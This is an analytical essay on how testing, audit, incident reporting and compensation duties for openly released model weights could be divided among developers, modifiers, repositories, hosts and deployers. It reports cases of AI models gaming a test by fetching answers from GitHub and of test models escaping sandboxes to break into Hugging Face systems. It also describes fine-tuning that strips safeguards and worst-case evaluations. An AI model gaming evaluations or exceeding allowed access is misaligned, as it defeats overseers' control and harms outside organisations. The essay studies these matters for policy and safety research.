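# Who bears assurance obligations for openly released model weights

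## What open weights are, who handles them, and what assurance means

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download. The parameters, or weights, are numbers that training adjusts until the model turns a prompt into useful text, code or images. The finished file captures what the model has learned, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary*. Someone who has that file, a program to run it and enough hardware has a complete working model and needs no account with the company that trained it.

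They can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a fairly small set of new examples. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a hospital's notes or a little-spoken language, but it can also remove the model's refusals to help with crimes. Running a copy on one's own machines also keeps sensitive data on site and prevents the version from changing unexpectedly. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the file on servers that it or a partner controls, and customers send requests over the internet.

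Open-weight and closed models are now close in ability. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists the Chinese models GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open-weight models. It also cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Because the gap is so small, it matters a good deal who has to show that a published model is acceptably safe, and who pays if it is not.

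### Open-weight and open-source

People often call these models open-source, which usually overstates what the developer has published. An open-source software licence gives users the code and the right to modify and redistribute it. Many AI developers publish a model's weights but withhold much of its training data and code. Outsiders can then run and alter the model, but they cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. Some developers publish more. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop with the code-sharing site GitHub, ranks AI2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia as more open than Meta's Llama 3 because they come with more components and fewer restrictions.

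Licences vary as well. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on the download site Hugging Face, shows a shift from licences that permit open use towards licences with acceptable-use policies, which list forbidden uses. Such a list gives the developer little more than grounds for complaint, because anyone who has the weights can use the model in ways the licence forbids. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence ruled this out. The missing data and code, by contrast, limit what an outside assessor can find out.

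### One model from training to product

Within a few days in July 2026, most of the kinds of parties that handle open weights had handled Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot was its original developer, the organisation that trains a model and decides to publish its weights. Until publication, the original developer makes every decision about the model. It selects the training data, decides how thoroughly to test the model, and builds in safeguards, meaning any measures intended to stop the model from giving harmful help. It can sell access through its own service for a trial period first, or never publish the weights.

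Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July for developers to download, fine-tune and deploy, as Chang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*. It posted them on Hugging Face, a weight repository, or site that stores model files for download. In *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 张 (2026) reported that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and named six outside platforms that supported it on the first day. After the release, Moonshot could monitor traffic on its own paid service, but it could learn about use elsewhere only from download counts, public forums and whatever people chose to report.

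A repository's operator can see which account uploads a file and the description that comes with it. The operator can take the page down, make it harder to find, or ask users to accept terms before downloading. It cannot see what happens to the file after download, and Partnership on AI notes that enforcement through user accounts works better on uploaders than on downloaders. The number of models also makes oversight difficult. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) retrieved 2,556,240 model records from Hugging Face on 3 February 2026, far too many for staff to examine one by one.

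A modifier is anyone who changes published weights by fine-tuning, editing or compressing them, or by merging them with another model's weights. The result is called a derivative. For example, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot release, according to Faisal (2026) in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*. A modifier knows what it changed and can test the effect, but it rarely knows much about the original training. It can choose not to release its derivative, but once it does, it can't control the copies, just as the original developer can't control copies of the original weights.

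Re-uploading makes it harder to trace where a model came from. Some derivatives are also modified again, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that 7% of model downloads go to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* reconstructed family trees from several kinds of metadata because no single field reliably documented the parent model.

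Even a copy that has only been compressed can be hard to trace. Quantization, the usual method, stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) describes an attempt to re-create 23 published compressed versions of one small model, using the original weights and the compression type named on the model's information page, in which none of the results matched the published files. With the publisher's exact procedure, which the page had omitted, all 23 matched bit for bit. A downloader who has only the page therefore cannot confirm that the compressed file is a faithful copy of the model that somebody tested.

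Most businesses will rent a model of K3's size rather than run it themselves. They rent it from an inference host, a company that runs the model on its own machines and sells access. Three days after the release, TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) described one such arrangement, in which Fireworks AI supplied the computing capacity and the software that runs the model, while Microsoft's platform handled purchasing, identity, billing and governance. A host can see requests as they arrive, filter them, and cut off a customer or drop the model. Here those powers are divided between Microsoft, which knows who the customer is, and Fireworks, which supplies the software that answers the customer's requests.

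The deployer, the last party in the chain, is the organisation that uses the model in a product or process and decides what the model can access. If a bank connects K3 to its payment system, that is the bank's own choice, and nobody upstream could have foreseen it in detail. The bank receives its customers' complaints, and it can restrict the model's permissions or switch the product off.

One person can also be modifier, host and deployer at once on a home computer. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Release* that outsiders have little or no ability to monitor locally run models. In that case, nobody else in the chain sees what the person is doing until harm occurs, and perhaps not even then.

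### Why nobody can undo a release

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do this for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

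In a more dramatic closed-model case, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026) because it could not check each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The government later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026). The models came back with a new classifier, a program that screens for attempts to get round the safeguards (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*). Withdrawal, repair and return took less than three weeks because one company ran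 the models.

No comparable sequence is available for Kimi K3. If Moonshot and Hugging Face both deleted their copies, every other copy would still work. Releasing a newer version doesn't remove the older one either. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in November, but people who prefer K3 can keep using it with its flaws uncorrected.

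Permanent release does not mean equal access, though. In early 2025 Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the chips alone for running Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, would cost $200,000 or more, even at reduced precision. K3 has about seven times as many parameters. 张 calls the barrier to deploying it extremely high and names the sellers of computing infrastructure as the real beneficiaries. If most users of the largest models depend on a limited number of hosts, many people would lose access to a model if those hosts stopped serving it, though a well-funded group with its own machines would not. Hosts have little control over access to a small model that runs on a laptop.

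### The parts of assurance

Assurance is independently checked evidence that a model or organisation meets a stated standard. Suppose a developer claims that its model gives no useful help to a person writing ransomware. The claim means little until a standard specifies how skilled that person is, how many attempts they get and how much help is too much. An independent assessor then examines evidence such as test results, training records or logs of real use, and can ask for more. The result must also have consequences, or the developer has little reason to care about it. For example, a regulator may block the release, an insurer may raise the premium, or a customer may go elsewhere.

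*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent proposal for auditing AI. It uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation behind it. The narrower sense that matters for weights is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. In an audit, which is broader, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The paper proposes that outsiders do this with deep access to non-public information. It grades the result on four levels of confidence. The first corresponds to the best of current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company as well as honest error.

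Much of this depends on one party running the model. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the conditions behind them change, and they want continuous automated checks on, for example, how a company's online service behaves. This works when a single operator keeps the logs, knows which version is running and can issue a fix to everyone at once. Downloaded weights have no common log, and their users run many versions and can ignore any correction the original developer publishes. Brundage and colleagues therefore limit their framework to closed-weight models and say that only part of it applies to open-weight ones.

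Open weights make one part of an assessor's job easier, since anyone can study the model without the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues mention the independent safety research that followed the release of DeepSeek's R1. But assessors have too little evidence about how open models are used. Under the scheme in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), an assessor who lacks the access to rate any stage of a system's life cycle must give that stage the lowest of four ratings, and the whole system then gets the lowest rating too. Under that rule, an assessor could usefully rate a single hospital's installation of K3, but not K3 in all its uses, because nobody has access to them all.

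### Four duties and four questions

Responsibility for open weights covers at least four duties: to test, to submit to audit, to report incidents and to compensate. People who argue about open weights often treat these as a single duty to assign to somebody, but the four are easily merged or overlooked. In Partnership on AI's list of 15 measures, for example, one entry combines a developer's own tests with outside assessment, another covers channels for reporting incidents, and none covers compensation for people harmed by a model.

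Testing requires the model and some skill, so the original developer can test before publishing and a modifier can test again afterwards. An audit requires an organisation's records, which a hobbyist with a pseudonymous account does not have. Only a party that learns of an incident can report it, and for a downloaded model that is more likely to be the deployer or the victim than the company that trained it. Compensation requires only money and a legal reason to pay. A legislature could assign these duties to different parties, for example by requiring the original developer to test and the deployer to carry insurance. A developer that had tested carefully might still owe damages.

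Four questions help judge any proposal to place one of these duties on a particular party. The first is whether the party controls the relevant choice, which depends on the harm. Moonshot chose to publish the model, but the bank decides whether to connect it to a payment system. Many writers hold that responsibility should follow this kind of control. The second is whether the party can know the risk while it can still act on it. An original developer can test its own file but cannot inspect derivatives that do not exist yet, and a repository may hold a dangerous file for months without anyone there having run it.

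Model developers and the people who modify their models may differ greatly in their ability to pay for assurance. TechNode carried a report in July that investors had valued Moonshot at $35 billion, whereas a student may have made a popular derivative model.

The law may not be able to reach every party that handles open weights. The US government's June letter worked within hours because it went to an American company that ran the models itself. Moonshot is Chinese, some of the hosts that serve its model are American, and a modifier may be known only by a username, with no known country.

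## Open-weight incidents and who could have prevented them

### Image models adapted to make abuse material

Synthetic images of child sexual abuse are the clearest harm people have caused with open weights so far. Casper and colleagues report that the most common tools for making them are now modified open-weight diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. An offender can train a published model further or download a version somebody else has adapted. The same kind of adaptation can produce sexual images of a particular adult without their consent.

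This finding ranks the tools that offenders use. Casper and colleagues take it from work by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks abuse images online, and from two other publications, but they give no number of images or offenders. The ranking therefore does not show the marginal risk, meaning the harm that publishing the weights added to what would have happened anyway. Some offenders might have turned instead to closed services, where a company could have seen their requests and closed their accounts.

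The original developer chose the training images and decided to publish the weights. Casper and colleagues describe removing abuse material from training data as a widely accepted way to make models safer. They describe blocking whole websites with a lot of adult content as common but not standardised. Clean training data makes the offender's work harder, but a modifier can supply the missing material. After release, a repository can delete an adapted model once somebody recognises what it is for, but it cannot delete the copies people already have.

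The offender has the clearest legal duty, since making or keeping such images is a crime in many countries. The law is much less clear about what the company that trained the original model was required to do. Whether a victim could claim damages from that company is a separate question of liability.

### Text models with their safeguards removed

Casper and colleagues also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Anyone can confirm that such models exist on Hugging Face, where publishers advertise them with labels such as "uncensored". The evidence for models tuned to carry out crimes is thinner, and the paper cites only a single 2025 study of them.

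A label shows what a modifier wanted to remove, but little about what users then do. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives an example from Andrew Yoon, research director at the non-profit CivAI. Yoon told a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make a dangerous virus, and the model answered. This is good evidence that the model no longer refused such requests. MacCarthy does not say whether the answer was correct or went beyond what a library would offer, so the example is weak evidence of how much danger followed.

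People also have lawful reasons to want a model that refuses less. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff tried to use closed commercial models to analyse a break-in. The models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and ran it on their own machines, which also kept stolen passwords and attack records inside the company. A repository that deleted every model with weak safeguards would take some useful tools away from defenders.

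Some modifiers weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite a study in which well-meaning users did this through ordinary fine-tuning, and they note that standard evaluations often miss the change. Such modifiers may not know they have anything to disclose.

A modifier who deliberately removes safeguards has the most direct control, because the derivative would not exist without their work. The original developer can only make removal more laborious, because enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues. The repository is better placed to act here than with abuse images, since the uploader often states the purpose on the model's page. But Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that the United States had no enforceable rules specifically for developing or deploying open-weight models. Publishing a derivative without safeguards therefore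 broke no such rule there, although using it for fraud would break ordinary criminal law.

The incident over which a repository had the clearest control involved malware outside the model weights. The security firm HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face page that impersonated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its description almost word for word. According to an account of the firm's advisory on longform.social, the page included a program that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The page topped the site's list of trending models and showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though HiddenLayer thought the figures were almost certainly inflated to make it look trustworthy. OpenAI could complain about the impersonation, and a careful user could inspect the files before using them, but only Hugging Face could remove the page for everyone.

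### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta's Llama licence bans military use, but Özcan and colleagues report only an allegation that the Chinese military breached the ban. Even if true, the allegation would not establish whether Llama gave anyone an advantage that another model could not have supplied.

Meta could have kept the model's abilities from a foreign army only by not releasing the weights. A more thorough safety test would probably not have helped, because a military office can use the same summarising, translating and question-answering that a law firm does. After release, Meta could only object or perhaps sue, and derivatives may no longer carry the licence terms.

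The licence bound users by private agreement, and public law added little. According to Özcan and colleagues, a 2023 order by President Biden set safety standards and reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The remaining federal guidelines were voluntary. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to open and closed models alike, but they deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights.

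Meta also had its own safety framework. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released its most advanced open-weight series without publishing an assessment against that framework, which did not commit Meta to publishing one. Outsiders therefore could not check how Meta had weighed the decision to release.

### Kimi K3's test environment

In early August 2026 the American start-up Frontier Security reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had reached the internet during a test. According to *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026), Frontier was testing K3 on defensive security tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep a model away from outside systems. K3 found that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the test's own public files and searched them for the answers. Frontier's researchers called this specification gaming, which means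 reaching the measured goal by a route the tester did not intend. K3 did not break into anyone's systems.

Frontier and the UK government's AI Security Institute disagree about the cause. Frontier had built the sandbox with Inspect, the institute's free testing software, and blamed a leak in the network settings. The institute called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users have to configure the software themselves. 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026) reports that the settings contained a list of permitted websites for maintaining software packages and that GitHub was on it, which favours the institute. K3 used access that the configuration allowed, though several headlines called the episode an escape. Moonshot declined to comment to the newspaper.

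Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, also argued that K3's use of the loophole suggested it lacked other models' internal guardrails. To show that, Frontier would need to test other models in the same sandbox. The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say* reports that Frontier's own researchers warned that other models with similar access could probably find the same shortcut, which weakens his argument.

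The tester was best placed to prevent the episode, because tighter network settings would have stopped it whatever K3 tried. Moonshot could have trained the model to respect such limits, but only before it published the weights on 27 July. It is hard to see what legal duty anyone broke, since no outsider suffered harm.

An earlier government test is further evidence of what Moonshot could have known. Moonshot first offered K3 as a service on 16 July, which gave outsiders eleven days to examine it before the weights came out. The British institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published their joint results on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation had no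 active defenders. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, which the testers ran with outer safeguards switched off.

Moonshot therefore had four days' public notice of a specific weakness but released the weights on schedule. It could have delayed the release to strengthen the safeguards, though people modifying the model could later have removed the improvements. A delay would also have given defenders more time. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes the British institute as warning that month of a "short window" before today's leading cyber abilities might become accessible without closed companies' safeguards. But the results did not oblige Moonshot to act. MacCarthy writes that even the US government's voluntary review of new models apparently leaves out open-weight ones, and he cites the K3 episode as a reason to include them.

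### The Hugging Face breach and what OpenAI could do about it

In July 2026 closed models did far more damage than K3 had, and the company that ran them could respond in ways that Moonshot could not. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The models got out of the test environment to look for solutions to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, according to OpenAI's later technical report.

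Hugging Face detected the intrusion, closed it off, disclosed it on 16 July and reported it to the police. Its staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack from. At that point they did not know which model was behind it, or whether it was a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight model running without restrictions.

OpenAI had the records that answered this question. It noticed suspicious activity on its network on 19 July, informed Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. In a statement updated over the following week, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and barred its researchers from using it. It said it was contacting the owners of other services whose accounts the models had used. It had also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the breach, and the research organisations METR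 and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) recount in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI also disclosed the breach to the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act. They argue that the Act made this breach reportable but may not cover future ones. The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" to the office without undue delay, but it is not entirely clear how serious an incident must be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the later RubyGems incident, although the office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questioned whether the Act covers models that escape during testing at all.

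OpenAI was slow to respond even though it controlled its models. Its technical report shows that staff had seen forbidden internet access in late May. After an alert on 27 June, the employees on call advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the company found that its models had taken over an internal service. It took the service offline, made repairs and resumed cyber testing on 7 July, four days before the breach began. OpenAI noticed the breach six days after it ended.

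Outsiders at least knew whom to press for answers. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were demanding more detail within days of the announcement. In October the Commission revealed that the AI Office had sent formal questions to OpenAI, and to Anthropic about a separate case in which one of its models gained access to three outside organisations. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to the Euronews reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

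If a stranger had instead carried out the same break-in with a downloaded model, Hugging Face would still have found the intrusion, repaired its systems and called the police. The model's developer would have learned of the attack from the news. It could have described how the model usually behaves and perhaps helped investigators recognise the model, but it would have had no record of the attack. The AI Office could have asked the developer how it tested the model before release, but would have had to direct questions about the break-in to the attacker, whom nobody had identified.

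If the stranger ran the model through an inference host, the host would have had an account, a payment method and possibly a log of requests. It could have traced the activity, cut the customer off, warned the victim and informed a regulator, as OpenAI did. If the stranger used a private machine, only the stranger would have had any records of the activity. No one could have restricted access to the model itself in either case.

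Meta may soon offer a real comparison between closed and open models. MacCarthy describes how Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through an outside testing firm's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August. It planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If a tester made the same mistake with a downloaded copy, Meta would know only if somebody told it. Frontier voluntarily made its report about K3 public.

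### Which incidents come to light

The incidents on record are a poor sample of what people do with open weights. Accidents at closed-model companies become public fairly often, because the companies keep logs and regulators, customers and journalists question them. MacCarthy concedes that some of the most disturbing recent examples involve closed models. That may be partly because those models are easier to monitor.

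Misuse of open weights becomes visible when someone publishes a derivative, images circulate, or a researcher reports a test. A criminal who writes fraudulent letters with a model at home leaves the letters, but usually no evidence of which model was used. Hugging Face had an unusually complete record of an attack and still could not identify the model from it.

Public incident databases have the same gaps. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists the Hugging Face breach as incident 1604, with twelve reports and OpenAI as the alleged developer and deployer. An entry on private misuse of a downloaded model might have to list the deployer as unknown. Entries can also be wrong about well-reported events. The AI-generated summary of *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, places the K3 test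 in Britain, but other accounts attribute the test to an American company that used British software.

Counts can therefore mislead in both directions. Thousands of derivatives without safeguards may include many that hardly anyone uses, while a short list of recorded attacks may omit most attacks. Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety. They are right, given how little anyone can observe, but such limited evidence also does not show that great hidden harm is already happening. These cases are more useful for working out who held which control than for estimating how often open weights cause harm.

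### Who could have acted, and when

In the table, "before" means before the original developer published the weights, and "after" means any time later. "Not at all" means that the party had no realistic way to prevent or limit the harm. The last row is the closed-model comparison.

| Case | Original developer | Modifier | Repository | Inference host | Deployer or user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse images from adapted image models | Before: training data and the decision to publish | After: could refuse to make or share the adapted model | After: could remove models it recognises | After, if the offender rents the model | After: the offender |
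| Text models without safeguards | Before, though modifiers can undo the work | After: could keep the safeguards or not publish | After: labels often state the purpose | After, for rented use only | After: decides what to use the model for |
| Fake OpenAI model page | After, by complaining | After: the uploader, who posed as the developer | After: could remove the page | Not at all | After: could inspect the files first |
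| Alleged military use of Llama | Before: the decision to publish | After: any modifier working for the military | Not at all | Not at all, if the military has its own machines | After: the alleged user |
| Kimi K3 test | Before: training | No modifier reported | Not at all | Not at all | After: the tester's network settings |
| Hugging Face breach | Throughout: OpenAI ran the models and the test | None | Hugging Face, as the victim, could only defend itself | OpenAI itself | OpenAI itself |

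## What evaluation and audit can certify about weights that others will change

Before they published the weights, Moonshot and Meta had most of their influence over what people did with their models. Any assurance an original developer offers therefore has to rest largely on work it did before release. The usual evidence comes from sending dangerous requests to the version it is about to release and counting how often the model refuses. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) objects that such tests examine only the released version, whereas a determined attacker may fine-tune the model first. A developer may truthfully report that its model refuses 99 of 100 dangerous requests, while an "uncensored" derivative on the same website refuses none.

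A useful certificate has to cover what people can turn the weights into. It needs to establish, roughly, that nobody with less than a stated amount of skill, money and data can modify the model so that it gives substantial help with a stated harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint product of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, applies a similar test. It permits unrestricted release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable both for the base model and for the versions people may make from it, including maliciously fine-tuned ones.

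The assumed attacker matters as much as the harm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably interpret or compare test results unless the evaluators state which attacker they assumed. It recommends that developers commit to an attacker profile before they design the test. Otherwise a developer could see its results and then choose an attacker weak enough for its model to pass.

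Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors whose expertise and computing power rival those of the model's developer. An evaluator can't treat these groups separately or test only what a novice could do alone, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

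Worst-case evaluation, which tests a model after a capable adversary has modified it, is also limited by the testers' methods. If they fail to make the model dangerous, they have shown only that those methods don't work. Tse and colleagues describe such tests as giving a tighter upper bound on what people could extract from the weights, which is right only if the testers are at least as good as the attackers the certificate is supposed to cover.

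### OpenAI's worst-case evaluation of gpt-oss

Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ran the study on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two versions. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own tools for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results on tasks it attempts.

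They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to almost zero while its general ability held up. Then they tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, competition puzzles in which the player must break into a deliberately vulnerable program. They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test and blocked websites with solutions to prevent the kind of shortcut that Kimi K3 later took in Frontier Security's test.

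OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below its "High" level of capability. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. If the modified gpt-oss did no better than o3, OpenAI could infer that it was probably below High as well.

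In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of the company's four benchmarks and did worse on the others. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned model exceeded the approximate expert score of 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

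Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. The gain on professional puzzles was within the margin of error, and the modified model still scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set.

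OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology evaluations. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

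The comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to its open rivals, since the team did not fine-tune the rivals. This supports the conclusion that the release added little. But the team may have underestimated what gpt-oss could do. They had small training sets and simple tools, and did not try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. They also tested a near-final version of the model, which they describe as similar in capability to the published one.

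The finding also dates from August 2025. "No better than o3" was reassuring when o3 was near the frontier and nobody thought it dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that tracks the gap between open and closed systems, lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. An assessor using the same method today would need a new reference model, and might not find one that is both comparable and safe.

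### What outside review added

OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to criticise the method. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account (METR, 2025) to OpenAI for approval. It could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR initially received a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a different model, o4-mini.

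METR made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI's model card lists as adopted. Some led to real improvements, such as OpenAI correcting a protocol benchmark that had overestimated performance and rerunning all the models on it. The main unresolved disagreement was over METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. METR could therefore comment on how well OpenAI had measured the model, but nobody outside the company could check whether the measurements justified the classification.

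METR also points out a case that OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker do not cover. A biology start-up might heavily retrain gpt-oss for legitimate purposes and publish the result, which others could then modify further. Each party might stay within the budget OpenAI assumed, while their combined work exceeded it.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold what it knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the model from learning it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch after filtering out biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. A program flagged any document containing two or more terms from a list that included "pathogen". The strictest filter discarded every flagged document, removing 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. In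 a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final phase and restored those that looked harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), over ten times better than safeguards added after training. They showed no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. They also still lacked the filtered knowledge after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text. The same fine-tuning quickly defeated circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material. People who modify filtered models are therefore less likely to undo the protection by accident.

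These models were much smaller than K3, and the researchers measured factual knowledge with harmless stand-in questions. Even that was difficult, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test. They therefore used subsets that were harder to guess.

The method does not stop a model from using the missing information when someone supplies it at run time. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper could simply read it, so the model may add little. Casper and colleagues are less sure. They note that human experts search for technical answers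 better than novices do, and that the same may be true of models with knowledge of the field, though they know of no direct test on large models.

The evidence from gpt-oss is less encouraging. OpenAI filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet the model performed about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose data had not been reduced in the same way. Casper and colleagues suggest that the details of the filter matter a great deal, and complain that developers often don't publish how much they removed. They conclude that filtering works best for whole scientific fields. It does less to change general tendencies such as toxicity, and it may be hard to apply to hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

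Data filtering could support a certificate about biological risks, but probably not one about cyberattacks. An assessor with only the weights can test whether the model lacks certain knowledge. The assessor needs the training records to confirm what the developer removed and to check whether the developer might have missed something the test doesn't cover.

### How long safeguards last

Safeguard designers report much stronger resistance to fine-tuning than other researchers find. Papers proposing a defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best survive only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. *Deep Ignorance* reports resistance to 10,000 steps, but the defence's designers ran those attacks themselves.

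Measuring resistance in training steps also makes the protection seem more expensive to break than it is. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. Casper and colleagues warn that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it is unclear whether finding suitable training data would hold an attacker back. The attacker in OpenAI's study had a budget of millions of dollars. A certificate that states resistance only in training steps could therefore mislead an insurer or a regulator, who would want to know how much money, time and expertise an attack takes.

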